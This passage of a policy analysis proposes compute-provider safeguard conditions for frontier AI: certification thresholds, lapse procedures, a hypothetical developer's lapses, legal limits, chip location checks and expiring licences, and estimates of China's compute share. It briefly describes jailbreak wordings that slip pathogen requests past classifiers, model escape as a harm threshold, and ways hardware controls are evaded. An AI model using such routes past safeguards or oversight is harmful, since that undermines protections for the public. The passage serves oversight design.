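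A condition of this kind could still appear in a contract or an individual licence. The Microsoft agreement shows that companies can accept obligations on responsible AI as part of a deal to supply computing power. US law generally keeps export licence details confidential, so BIS could have required safeguards from a particular buyer without the public knowing. However, a private requirement on one buyer wouldn't set a minimum for its competitors.

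## What would a lawful safeguard condition have to contain?

A safeguard condition must specify which customers of a provider such as Amazon need a safety certificate and what the provider must do when one lapses. It also needs a published standard for the certificate, a way to appeal, and terms for developers that own their chips. None of the laws described so far contains all of this, so the condition below is a model, with parts borrowed from 2026 bills and proposals.

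### Which customers need a certificate

Two recent drafts use financial thresholds to set their scope. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. It covers a system if its training compute cost over $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The framework behind it covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

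Revenue tests spare small companies, but they suit a condition on compute badly. A model in training has earned nothing, and a new developer could serve a dangerous model for a long time before earning $500 million. The model condition uses two other triggers:

- **Training:** a customer needs a certificate before it rents enough capacity, from all providers together, to perform 10²⁶ operations within 90 days. At 40% utilisation that is about 32,000 H100s.
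- **Serving:** a customer needs a certificate before it offers outside users a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a modified copy of one, on any number of chips.

The number of chips can't trigger the second duty, because a few dozen chips can run a copy of a model, and many ordinary businesses rent that many. Customers would instead have to declare which models they serve, and a small host that lied might go undetected for months. The regulator would also need the power to add a model by name, in case a developer reaches dangerous capabilities with less computing power.

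### Who writes the standard

Each developer's own safety policy would be the easiest standard to cite, but Cedar could meet it by weakening its policy. METR's list of companies with such policies includes Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also supply compute. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found that they fell short.

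In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked for government-set standards with mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). FAR.AI, whose tests compared the leading models' safeguards, also signed.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November that names no author, describes how a government might do this. It proposes a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months.

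With such a scale, the condition could simply be that suppliers serve only developers whose safeguards match their model's hazard level. But nobody has filled in the levels yet, and the outline doesn't mention chip sellers or cloud providers. The comparison with biosafety is also imperfect, because a model can become more dangerous after release if someone gives it better tools or finds a way past its safeguards, whereas a virus in a freezer stays about as dangerous as it was. Certificates would therefore need short expiry dates.

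Other candidates cover parts of the problem:

- The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives each one four scores from zero to three, for the capability it unlocks, the range of attacks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. The scale could help decide how quickly a developer must respond. The draft concerns cyber misuse, and the Forum advises against relying on it while it takes comments until 21 December.
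- METR (2025) offers an example policy drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but doesn't believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.
- Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, address models whose weights anyone can download. Their contributors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer.

The White House has a framework for testing frontier models' cyber risks, and asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. It doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. A secret standard wouldn't work here, because Amazon would need to read it to apply it, and Cedar would need to read it to appeal against it. The test questions should stay secret, though, or Cedar could train its model to pass them.

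In November, California officials proposed that the government set the standard and that licensed independent organisations turn it into tests and carry them out, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The model condition divides the work in the same way, so Amazon neither sets the standard nor designs or runs the tests.

### What happens when a certificate lapses

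A training certificate would cover how Cedar protects the weights, when it will test partly trained versions and which safeguards it plans to add. It can't name the exact weights and classifier, as a serving certificate would, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Cedar's own statement wouldn't count as evidence for either certificate because, as Brundage (2026) warns, outsiders can't reliably check such claims. Providers would look up certificates in a public register.

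| Reason for the lapse | During training | While serving |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator is late | Work continues for up to 60 days | Service continues for up to 60 days |
| The evaluator finds a fault | 14 days to fix it on half the chips, then a pause | 72 hours to fix it or switch off the affected functions, then disconnection from outside users |
| The regulator finds an imminent danger | Immediate pause | Immediate disconnection |

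US administrative law already treats many licences as the first row describes. A company that applies for renewal on time keeps its licence until the agency decides.

Reducing capacity makes sense during training, where fewer chips mean a slower run, but it does little to prevent misuse once a model is in service. If Amazon took away half of Cedar's chips, Cedar's users would wait longer, but a request for help with a pathogen would be as likely to succeed as before.

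Officials disagree with Anthropic about who should decide in an emergency. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Some frontier AI laws already use these thresholds, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The California proposal would let officials halt a model at once, and the developer could go to court afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed.

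Going to a judge first protects developers from a careless or political order, but a working method for getting a model's help with pathogens could spread before the hearing. For imminent dangers, the model condition follows California's sequence but adds that the order ends after ten days unless a judge extends it. In other cases, Cedar can appeal to a technical panel and then a court before Amazon pauses or disconnects anything. Amazon isn't liable to Cedar for following the register in good faith.

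### Cedar loses its certificate twice

Suppose Cedar is training a model on 50,000 H100s from Amazon, and the training would take 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. On day 30, its training certificate comes up for renewal. The evaluator refuses to renew it because it found a copy of the partly trained weights on a badly protected office server.

Amazon halves the capacity, so Cedar makes only seven days' progress over the next 14 days. In that time it neither fixes the problem nor appeals. On day 44, with about 64% of the operations done, Cedar saves the weights and Amazon pauses the run. The evaluator approves new security on day 54, and training resumes and finishes 17 days late.

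At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the full cluster costs $2.4 million a day. The idle chips would cost about $41 million, on top of $139 million for the run. The condition should make Cedar pay for the idle chips unless its appeal succeeds. If Amazon had to pay, it would have another reason to overlook the lapse.

If the certificate had lapsed in the last week of the run, Cedar could have finished training within the 14 days, but it would still have needed a serving certificate before releasing the model. Cedar might also take its saved weights to another provider on day 44. Oracle would find the lapse in the register and have to refuse, but a provider outside the scheme wouldn't have to refuse.

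Cedar later gets its serving certificate and offers the model to the public. One Monday at noon, the evaluator confirms that a newly published wording gets requests about pathogens past the classifier. Going back to an older version wouldn't help, because the wording works on that too. Cedar switches off detailed biology answers for everyone except verified researchers while it retrains the classifier, a change most of its customers don't notice. The evaluator checks the restriction on Wednesday and issues a temporary certificate.

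If Cedar had done nothing by Thursday noon, Amazon would have had to disconnect the service. A provider of raw capacity can't pick out one model within a customer's account, so the condition would require Cedar to run its public service in a separate one. Amazon could then close that account to users without deleting a hospital's stored records or stopping Cedar's other work. The 72 hours are a compromise, because anyone who had read the wording could have used it in the meantime.

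### Developers that own their chips

To cover Google, the condition has to bind whoever operates the chips, whether or not anyone rents them. The Remote Access Rule is a precedent because it applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. Google is unlikely to cut off its own lab, so someone else has to report any lapse in the lab's safeguards.

The hazard-scale outline would place federal examiners at developers, with full access to their facilities and models. Under the model condition, the examiners would report a lapse directly to the regulator, which could order a pause and tell chip suppliers to hold the next delivery.

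Google would also need to face a large enough fine. The AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing power that Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 would rent for about $76 million a day. A fine of $2 million a day would add less than 3% to that cost.

### Four ways to impose the condition

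| Route | Whom it could bind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | All providers in the country, including developers that own their chips | Needs enough votes to survive a veto |
| Export licence | Foreign buyers of US-controlled chips | Doesn't cover data centres inside the US |
| Public contract or subsidy | Companies that want the money | They can turn it down |
| Voluntary standard | Companies that sign | No penalty, and possible trouble with competition law |

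A statute is the only route that could cover all the large American developers, but passing one would be hard. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). After the November elections, Democrats have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ending a filibuster would therefore take at least four Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Supporters might instead attach the condition to a bill that the president wants to sign. Members of Congress are already trying to put stricter chip export controls into the year-end defence bill.

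A state could act sooner. Tam, in *United States*, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, and a certificate could build on those audits. But the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would as first written bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. A state duty on Amazon might not be covered by that wording, though Cedar would argue that the effect on developers is the same.

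An export licence is quicker because BIS can add terms without a vote in Congress, but it protects the customer less. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on administrative procedure and judicial review, so Cedar couldn't count on the appeal in the model condition.

Governments can also attach the condition to tax benefits and purchases. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would make data centres' tax benefits depend on efficiency and sustainability standards. A similar bill could also require safety certificates. Direct purchases offer less leverage. The hazard-scale outline puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing in commercial AI at nearly $200 million, whereas Anthropic's commitment to Amazon alone averages about $11 billion a year.

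A voluntary standard needs no new law. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). His proposal would apply to developers, but cloud companies could make a similar promise about whom they supply.

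Competition law makes that risky. In the 1950s, an American gas industry association tested gas burners and gave approved ones a seal, and gas companies refused to supply gas for one burner that lacked it. The burner's maker sued, alleging that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors influenced them. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the case proceed. Courts have since become more willing to weigh the reasons for such agreements. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build models that compete with Cedar's, so Cedar could make much the same complaint if they jointly refused to supply it.

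### Offering chips in return for safeguards

Meeting the condition could also earn an exemption. The Remote Access Rule does something similar on a small scale, exempting American companies in Malaysia and four other countries in return for monthly reports to BIS. BIS could offer a similar exemption to any data centre in those countries that hosts only certified models.

A data centre in Malaysia would then have a reason to ask Cedar for a certificate and to prove that it had asked. If it stopped checking, it would lose future deliveries, and withholding deliveries is easier than switching off chips already in use. This incentive works only for companies that already face a restriction the government can lift. A developer in Texas needs no export licence, so the government would have to offer it something else, such as tax relief or faster permits for power.

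### Does export law cover a computing service?

US export law controls goods, software and technology that someone sends or transfers. When a data centre in Japan rents out a chip, it ships nothing to the user. For that reason, BIS used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", its export regulations.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Remote Access Rule appears to expand BIS's authority to cover that service, even when a foreign company provides it. The firm notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers, and that the bill hasn't become law. It concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

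But BIS is still regulating the hardware. Under the rule, switching a data centre to a prohibited use counts as an in-country transfer of the chips, which needs a licence. A safeguard condition could work the same way, with a licence that lets the Japanese data centre have the chips only while it hosts certified models.

This reply is fairly convincing for new shipments, where the buyer accepts the term before the chips leave. It is weaker for chips exported years ago without such a term, because the data centre's only new act would be to take on a customer, and a court might decide that this transferred nothing.

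### Can the government make a provider monitor its customers?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply when a private company searches for its own reasons, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) compares compute providers with online platforms that scan for images of child abuse. Several courts have held that the platforms weren't government agents, because the law required them to report images they knew about but not to look for them. If a law ordered Amazon to read Cedar's training data, that argument would probably fail.

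Requiring billing records carries less legal risk. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials have no Fourth Amendment protection, because the caller gives them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and payment details the same way, but to protect encrypted content. Courts disagree about whether investigators need a warrant to open files that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Two federal appeals courts have ruled against investigators who did this without one, while two others have allowed it. If Amazon's workload classifier flagged Cedar, the regulator might therefore need a warrant to look at Cedar's files.

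The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say, but the government can generally require commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A report of Cedar's chip-hours should pass that test, but Amazon's opinion on whether Cedar's model could help an attacker might not. Lu argues that forcing providers to write software to get around their own encryption would also be compelled speech. Some scholars reply that purely functional code isn't speech. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an iPhone, but the courts never settled it because the FBI got in another way.

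The model condition avoids most of these problems by requiring little of Amazon. Amazon reports chip-hours, looks up a certificate and compares hashes, while the evaluator examines the model with Cedar's consent. Cedar could object that its consent isn't freely given if it can't get compute otherwise. But some courts accept consent based on terms of service that users rarely read, and a specific term in a negotiated contract is better evidence of consent than those.

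A statute should also let Amazon and Cedar challenge a demand for records before they comply. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police inspect hotel guest registers without giving the hotels that chance. Lu acknowledges that narrow limits make compute monitoring less useful because regulators receive less information. Under the model condition, the regulator would depend on evaluators and examiners for nearly all its information except chip-hours.

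## Could the chips themselves enforce the condition?

Amazon can cut off a cloud customer in minutes, but Nvidia loses control of a chip once it sells it. The buyer can resell the chip, ship it to another country or use it to run a model with no safeguards, and Nvidia can only refuse the buyer's next order. Some researchers therefore want to build part of the enforcement into the chips. A safeguard condition could then apply to developers that own their chips rather than rent them from a cloud provider.

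The main proposals are to check a chip's location, to make it stop working unless someone renews its licence, and to limit how many chips can work together.

### Measuring distance with light

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several ways to locate chips and found that timing a signal was the most promising. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

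Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, close to Singapore. The check would work like this:

1. A trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark, sends a random number to one of the chips and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a device holding that chip's key.
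4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of delay. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

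Real networks are slower than this. Light travels at only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, cables take detours, busy routers hold up messages, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays make the chip look further away than it is. If a chip just across the border from Singapore takes 20 milliseconds to reply, the delay shows only that it is within 3,000 km, a range that includes Shenzhen.

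The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down where the chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using past measurements to find the location that best fits all the delays.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a bill on chip tracking, puts the median accuracy of location estimates at about 60 miles (100 km). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish a certified data centre from an uncertified one nearby.

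Even a perfect location check would say nothing about safeguards. It would give the same result whether or not Cedar's classifier was running.

### Licences that run out

An expiring licence would give a seller or regulator some of a landlord's power over chips that someone else owns. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such licences in their plan for halting large training runs. One possible design has five steps:

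1. The maker builds a chip that runs at full speed only with a valid licence, and adds a counter that the owner can't reset.
2. The owner applies for a licence for that particular chip, and a licensing body checks that the owner meets the legal conditions.
3. The licensing body signs a message that allows the chip, say, 2,160 hours of use, or 90 days of continuous running. It counts hours because a chip without a network connection has no reliable way to check the date.
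4. The owner loads the message, and the chip checks the signature and starts counting. This needs no internet connection, so researchers call it offline licensing.
5. When the hours run out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

With a 90-day licence, a developer that lost its safety certificate could keep using its chips for up to three months. The model condition in the previous section gives Cedar only 72 hours to fix a fault in a public service. A 72-hour licence would match that deadline, but a million chips would need about 122 million renewals a year. A licensing outage of a few days would also shut down developers that had done nothing wrong.

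This mechanism could put pressure on Google and SpaceX, which own their chips. But the regulator would have to control the licences, because Google designs its own TPUs and would otherwise renew its own licences.

The chip checks only the signature and the hours. Cedar could get a licence on Monday with a valid certificate, switch off its classifier on Tuesday and run the unprotected service until the licence expired.

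### Limits on linking chips

Frontier training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a limit on fast connections between chips would restrict the size of a training run. In what researchers call a fixed set, it might work as follows:

1. The maker or an auditor assigns each chip to a group of, say, 64, and stores the identities of the other 63 on it.
2. Before opening a fast connection, the chip requires proof of the other chip's identity.
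3. If the other chip belongs to the group, they connect at full speed. If it doesn't, they get a slow connection or none.

At 40% utilisation, 64 H100s would take about 124 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The owner could try to train across many groups, but the connections between them are slow. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would take more than four hours to send at one gigabit per second. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit.

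A fixed set would help enforce a ceiling on training, but it would do much less to prevent misuse, because Cedar could still use a single group of 64 to serve its model without a classifier. A regulator could allow larger groups only for developers with a training certificate, but an evaluator would still have to decide which developers qualified.

### Adding proof of what software is running

Any of these mechanisms would need attestation, the signed proof of which software a machine has loaded, to enforce a safeguard. Attestation is easiest to combine with expiring licences. To renew a machine's licence, Cedar would have to send an attestation, and the licensing body would renew the licence only if the model and classifier matched Cedar's certificate.

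Any machines that Cedar left out of attestation would then run out of licensed hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using offline licensing in a similar way, to disable AI servers that their owners haven't declared.

Research chips would remain a problem because a developer runs thousands of experiments, and no auditor could approve every program in advance. These chips would therefore have to be licensed to run almost any software, and Cedar could secretly use them to serve customers. Network traffic might not reveal this, because text uses very little bandwidth. Ten thousand simultaneous conversations, each producing 50 tokens a second, need only about 2 megabytes a second.

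In 2021 Nvidia tried to restrict a particular kind of work by selling graphics cards that roughly halved their own speed when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia soon released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had software that bypassed it. Mining was relatively easy to detect because every miner ran the same well-known calculation. A missing safeguard would be harder to detect, because a model performs almost the same calculations whether or not a separate classifier screens its answers.

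### What Nvidia has shipped

Location checking is already on the market, but the other two mechanisms are much less developed. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that some mechanisms, particularly those that need hardware changes, weren't ready to deploy.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring the health of data-centre chips. It was designed to estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed, which cites Reuters. Nvidia later required it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. The software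 lets these companies verify the location of their chips, but not of their customers, for BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't given a start date or said what will happen to operators that refuse.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were worth five H100s, 100,000 of them would be only 2.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. The program that runs on customers' machines is read-only, according to Nvidia, so it can report a problem but can't switch off a chip. The software's attestation feature works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

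Older chips may be able to support location checks. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a working prototype that a small team built for the H100 in a few weeks with readily available software.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from diverting American chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. On 3 December, congressional leaders cleared the last obstacle to including it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

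The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits would count as such a mechanism, so Commerce wouldn't have to require signal timing. A chip owner who could predict when an audit was coming would have time to hide the evidence.

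ZDNet Korea reports that the March version of the Chip Security Act doesn't require remote shut-off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the sentence it quotes, from an earlier version, says only that the bill doesn't require them. The act could therefore help BIS find a smuggled chip without giving it a way to stop the chip from running.

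Related bills also focus on diversion to China, and none would require a misuse safeguard. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

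### Can the owner tamper with the chip?

An owner may have years of physical access to a chip. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, a machine near the landmark could respond in its place while the real chip ran in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware (the chip's built-in software) is secure enough, and says new chips may be necessary.

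In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Proponents also reply that a control can be useful even if it can be evaded. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate signal timing as highly effective but recommend combining it with inspections. They cite a 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China, then fooled inspectors with non-working replicas bearing serial-number stickers. A replica couldn't have answered a landmark's challenge without a chip's key.

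This reply is convincing for large-scale smuggling, because extracting the keys from 10,000 chips could take a lot of skilled work. It is weaker for misuse, since someone who already has a dangerous model needs to tamper with only a few dozen chips to run it.

### New security risks and lost customers

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. An expiring licence would create this kind of risk. Anyone who stole the key for signing licences could keep smuggled chips running, and a hostile government that took control of the licensing body could stop other countries' chips.

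Location checks are less intrusive because they don't need to read the customer's data or be able to stop the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more secure device that could measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it was in a permitted area. Expiring licences lack this advantage, since they work only if they can stop the chip.

Foreign customers may not trust either feature. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Transformer reports that the US tracking proposals appear to have added to China's concerns. It also reports that critics of the bill fear foreign customers will switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

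In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $2.5–12.5 million a year.

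The feasibility objection to location checks looks weak now that Nvidia itself plans to require tracking. The objection about trust is much stronger for expiring licences than for location checks. A foreign government might accept an audit of where its chips are, but buying billions of dollars' worth of chips that Washington could shut down within weeks would be a much bigger risk.

### The chips already in use

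A firmware update could add location checks to some existing chips, but the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it. Reliable licences and limits on linking chips together would probably need new hardware, and major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years.

If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year after the new chips arrived, older chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, which would make them much less useful for frontier training. But the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still exist, except for those that had failed or been scrapped. At 40 chips per copy, they could run about half a million copies of a finished model.

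## How much frontier training runs outside the US-aligned chip supply?

Every control described so far depends on chips that American or allied companies design, make or own. China is the only country with a large alternative supply. At the end of 2025, Chinese-designed chips provided roughly 4–5% of the world's AI computing power, and many of them contained foreign parts. Published figures for China's share go as high as 15%, partly because some also include American chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented.

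### Chips, training compute or capable models

China's share depends heavily on what is being measured:

- **AI chips:** Chinese companies owned or used between 5% and 14% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, depending on whether smuggled and rented chips count.
- **Training compute:** The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, estimates that the US has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If nobody else trained on a large scale, China's share would be one-seventeenth, or about 6%.
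- **Capable models:** DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba all had models high on public leaderboards in late 2026, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. Alongside the five large American developers, that makes four out of nine.

The number of capable models matters most for misuse, because an attacker needs only one with weak safeguards. Compute is a poor guide to that number. IFP puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Heffernan reports IFP's estimate that the lag would be about 13 months without distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

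A Chinese model may still be weaker at the task an attacker cares about. In a joint US–UK assessment, Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest American models on cyber tasks. But a model can help someone attack a hospital's computer systems without matching the best American one.

### Four ways to get the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up the computing power that Chinese companies obtain by every route. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8–4.8 million, or about 14% of the world's 20 million. The US retains much more control over some routes than others.

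| Route | H100-equivalents (90% range) | What the US can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | Future sales |
| Smuggling | 452,000 (194,000–1.35 million) | Middlemen, if it catches them |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | Some parts and machinery, but not finished chips |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 (600,000–1.8 million) | The data-centre owner and its chip supply |

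If chips are "outside the US-aligned supply" only when nobody in the US or an allied country can withhold them, only Chinese-designed chips come close to qualifying, and they make up about 4.5% of the world total. Rented chips are the easiest of the four to control, because the data-centre owner can still disconnect the customer.

Even Chinese-designed chips contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024, and Chinese firms had stockpiled foreign memory before export controls took effect. Those controls can reduce Huawei's future output, but they don't remove the Ascend chips it has already made.

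### Why the published shares differ

Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for smuggled chips, or about 3% of the world total. Adding them brings China's share to roughly 8%.

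Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure from different data. Its chip-imports explorer, updated on 12 November 2026, combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. About 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, counting Chinese-made chips, and 72% has ended up in the US. ChinaTalk's count, excluding the rented chips, is about 9%.

These estimates aren't fully independent, since much of ChinaTalk's data on Huawei and legal imports comes from Epoch. Another check is a Chinese government speech that, as one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out, put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second) at the end of 2025. If these were 16-bit operations, the total would equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

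ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing China's AI services and training would need, and again arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match adds limited support for that figure because the second estimate depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use. ChinaTalk calculates that the work itself would require about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. It considers 10–30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

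*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the highest estimate of China's share, about 15%. It counts large clusters that researchers could identify rather than all chips sold, so the estimate depends partly on which owners reveal their clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems. The 15% estimate also uses data from early 2025, and Epoch's ownership figures show China's share falling over time.

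### How reliable are the smuggling and rental figures?

Epoch estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by court cases and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected shipments. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

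Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. One involves employees of the server maker Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Courts haven't yet tested most of the allegations. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Super Micro case broke, so one more large case could change the estimates considerably.

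Trade records support the idea that smuggling is substantial. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The mismatch could have innocent causes, but it is consistent with the court cases.

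The rental figure is even less certain. ChinaTalk's biggest unknown is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips overseas for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending signals abroad, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing can start the job from 4,000 km away. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Chinese companies have built up sophisticated operations for training models overseas.

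By October 2026, IFP estimated China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65%. IFP made that forecast before the Remote Access Rule, which restricts these overseas rentals.

### What China bought and made in 2026

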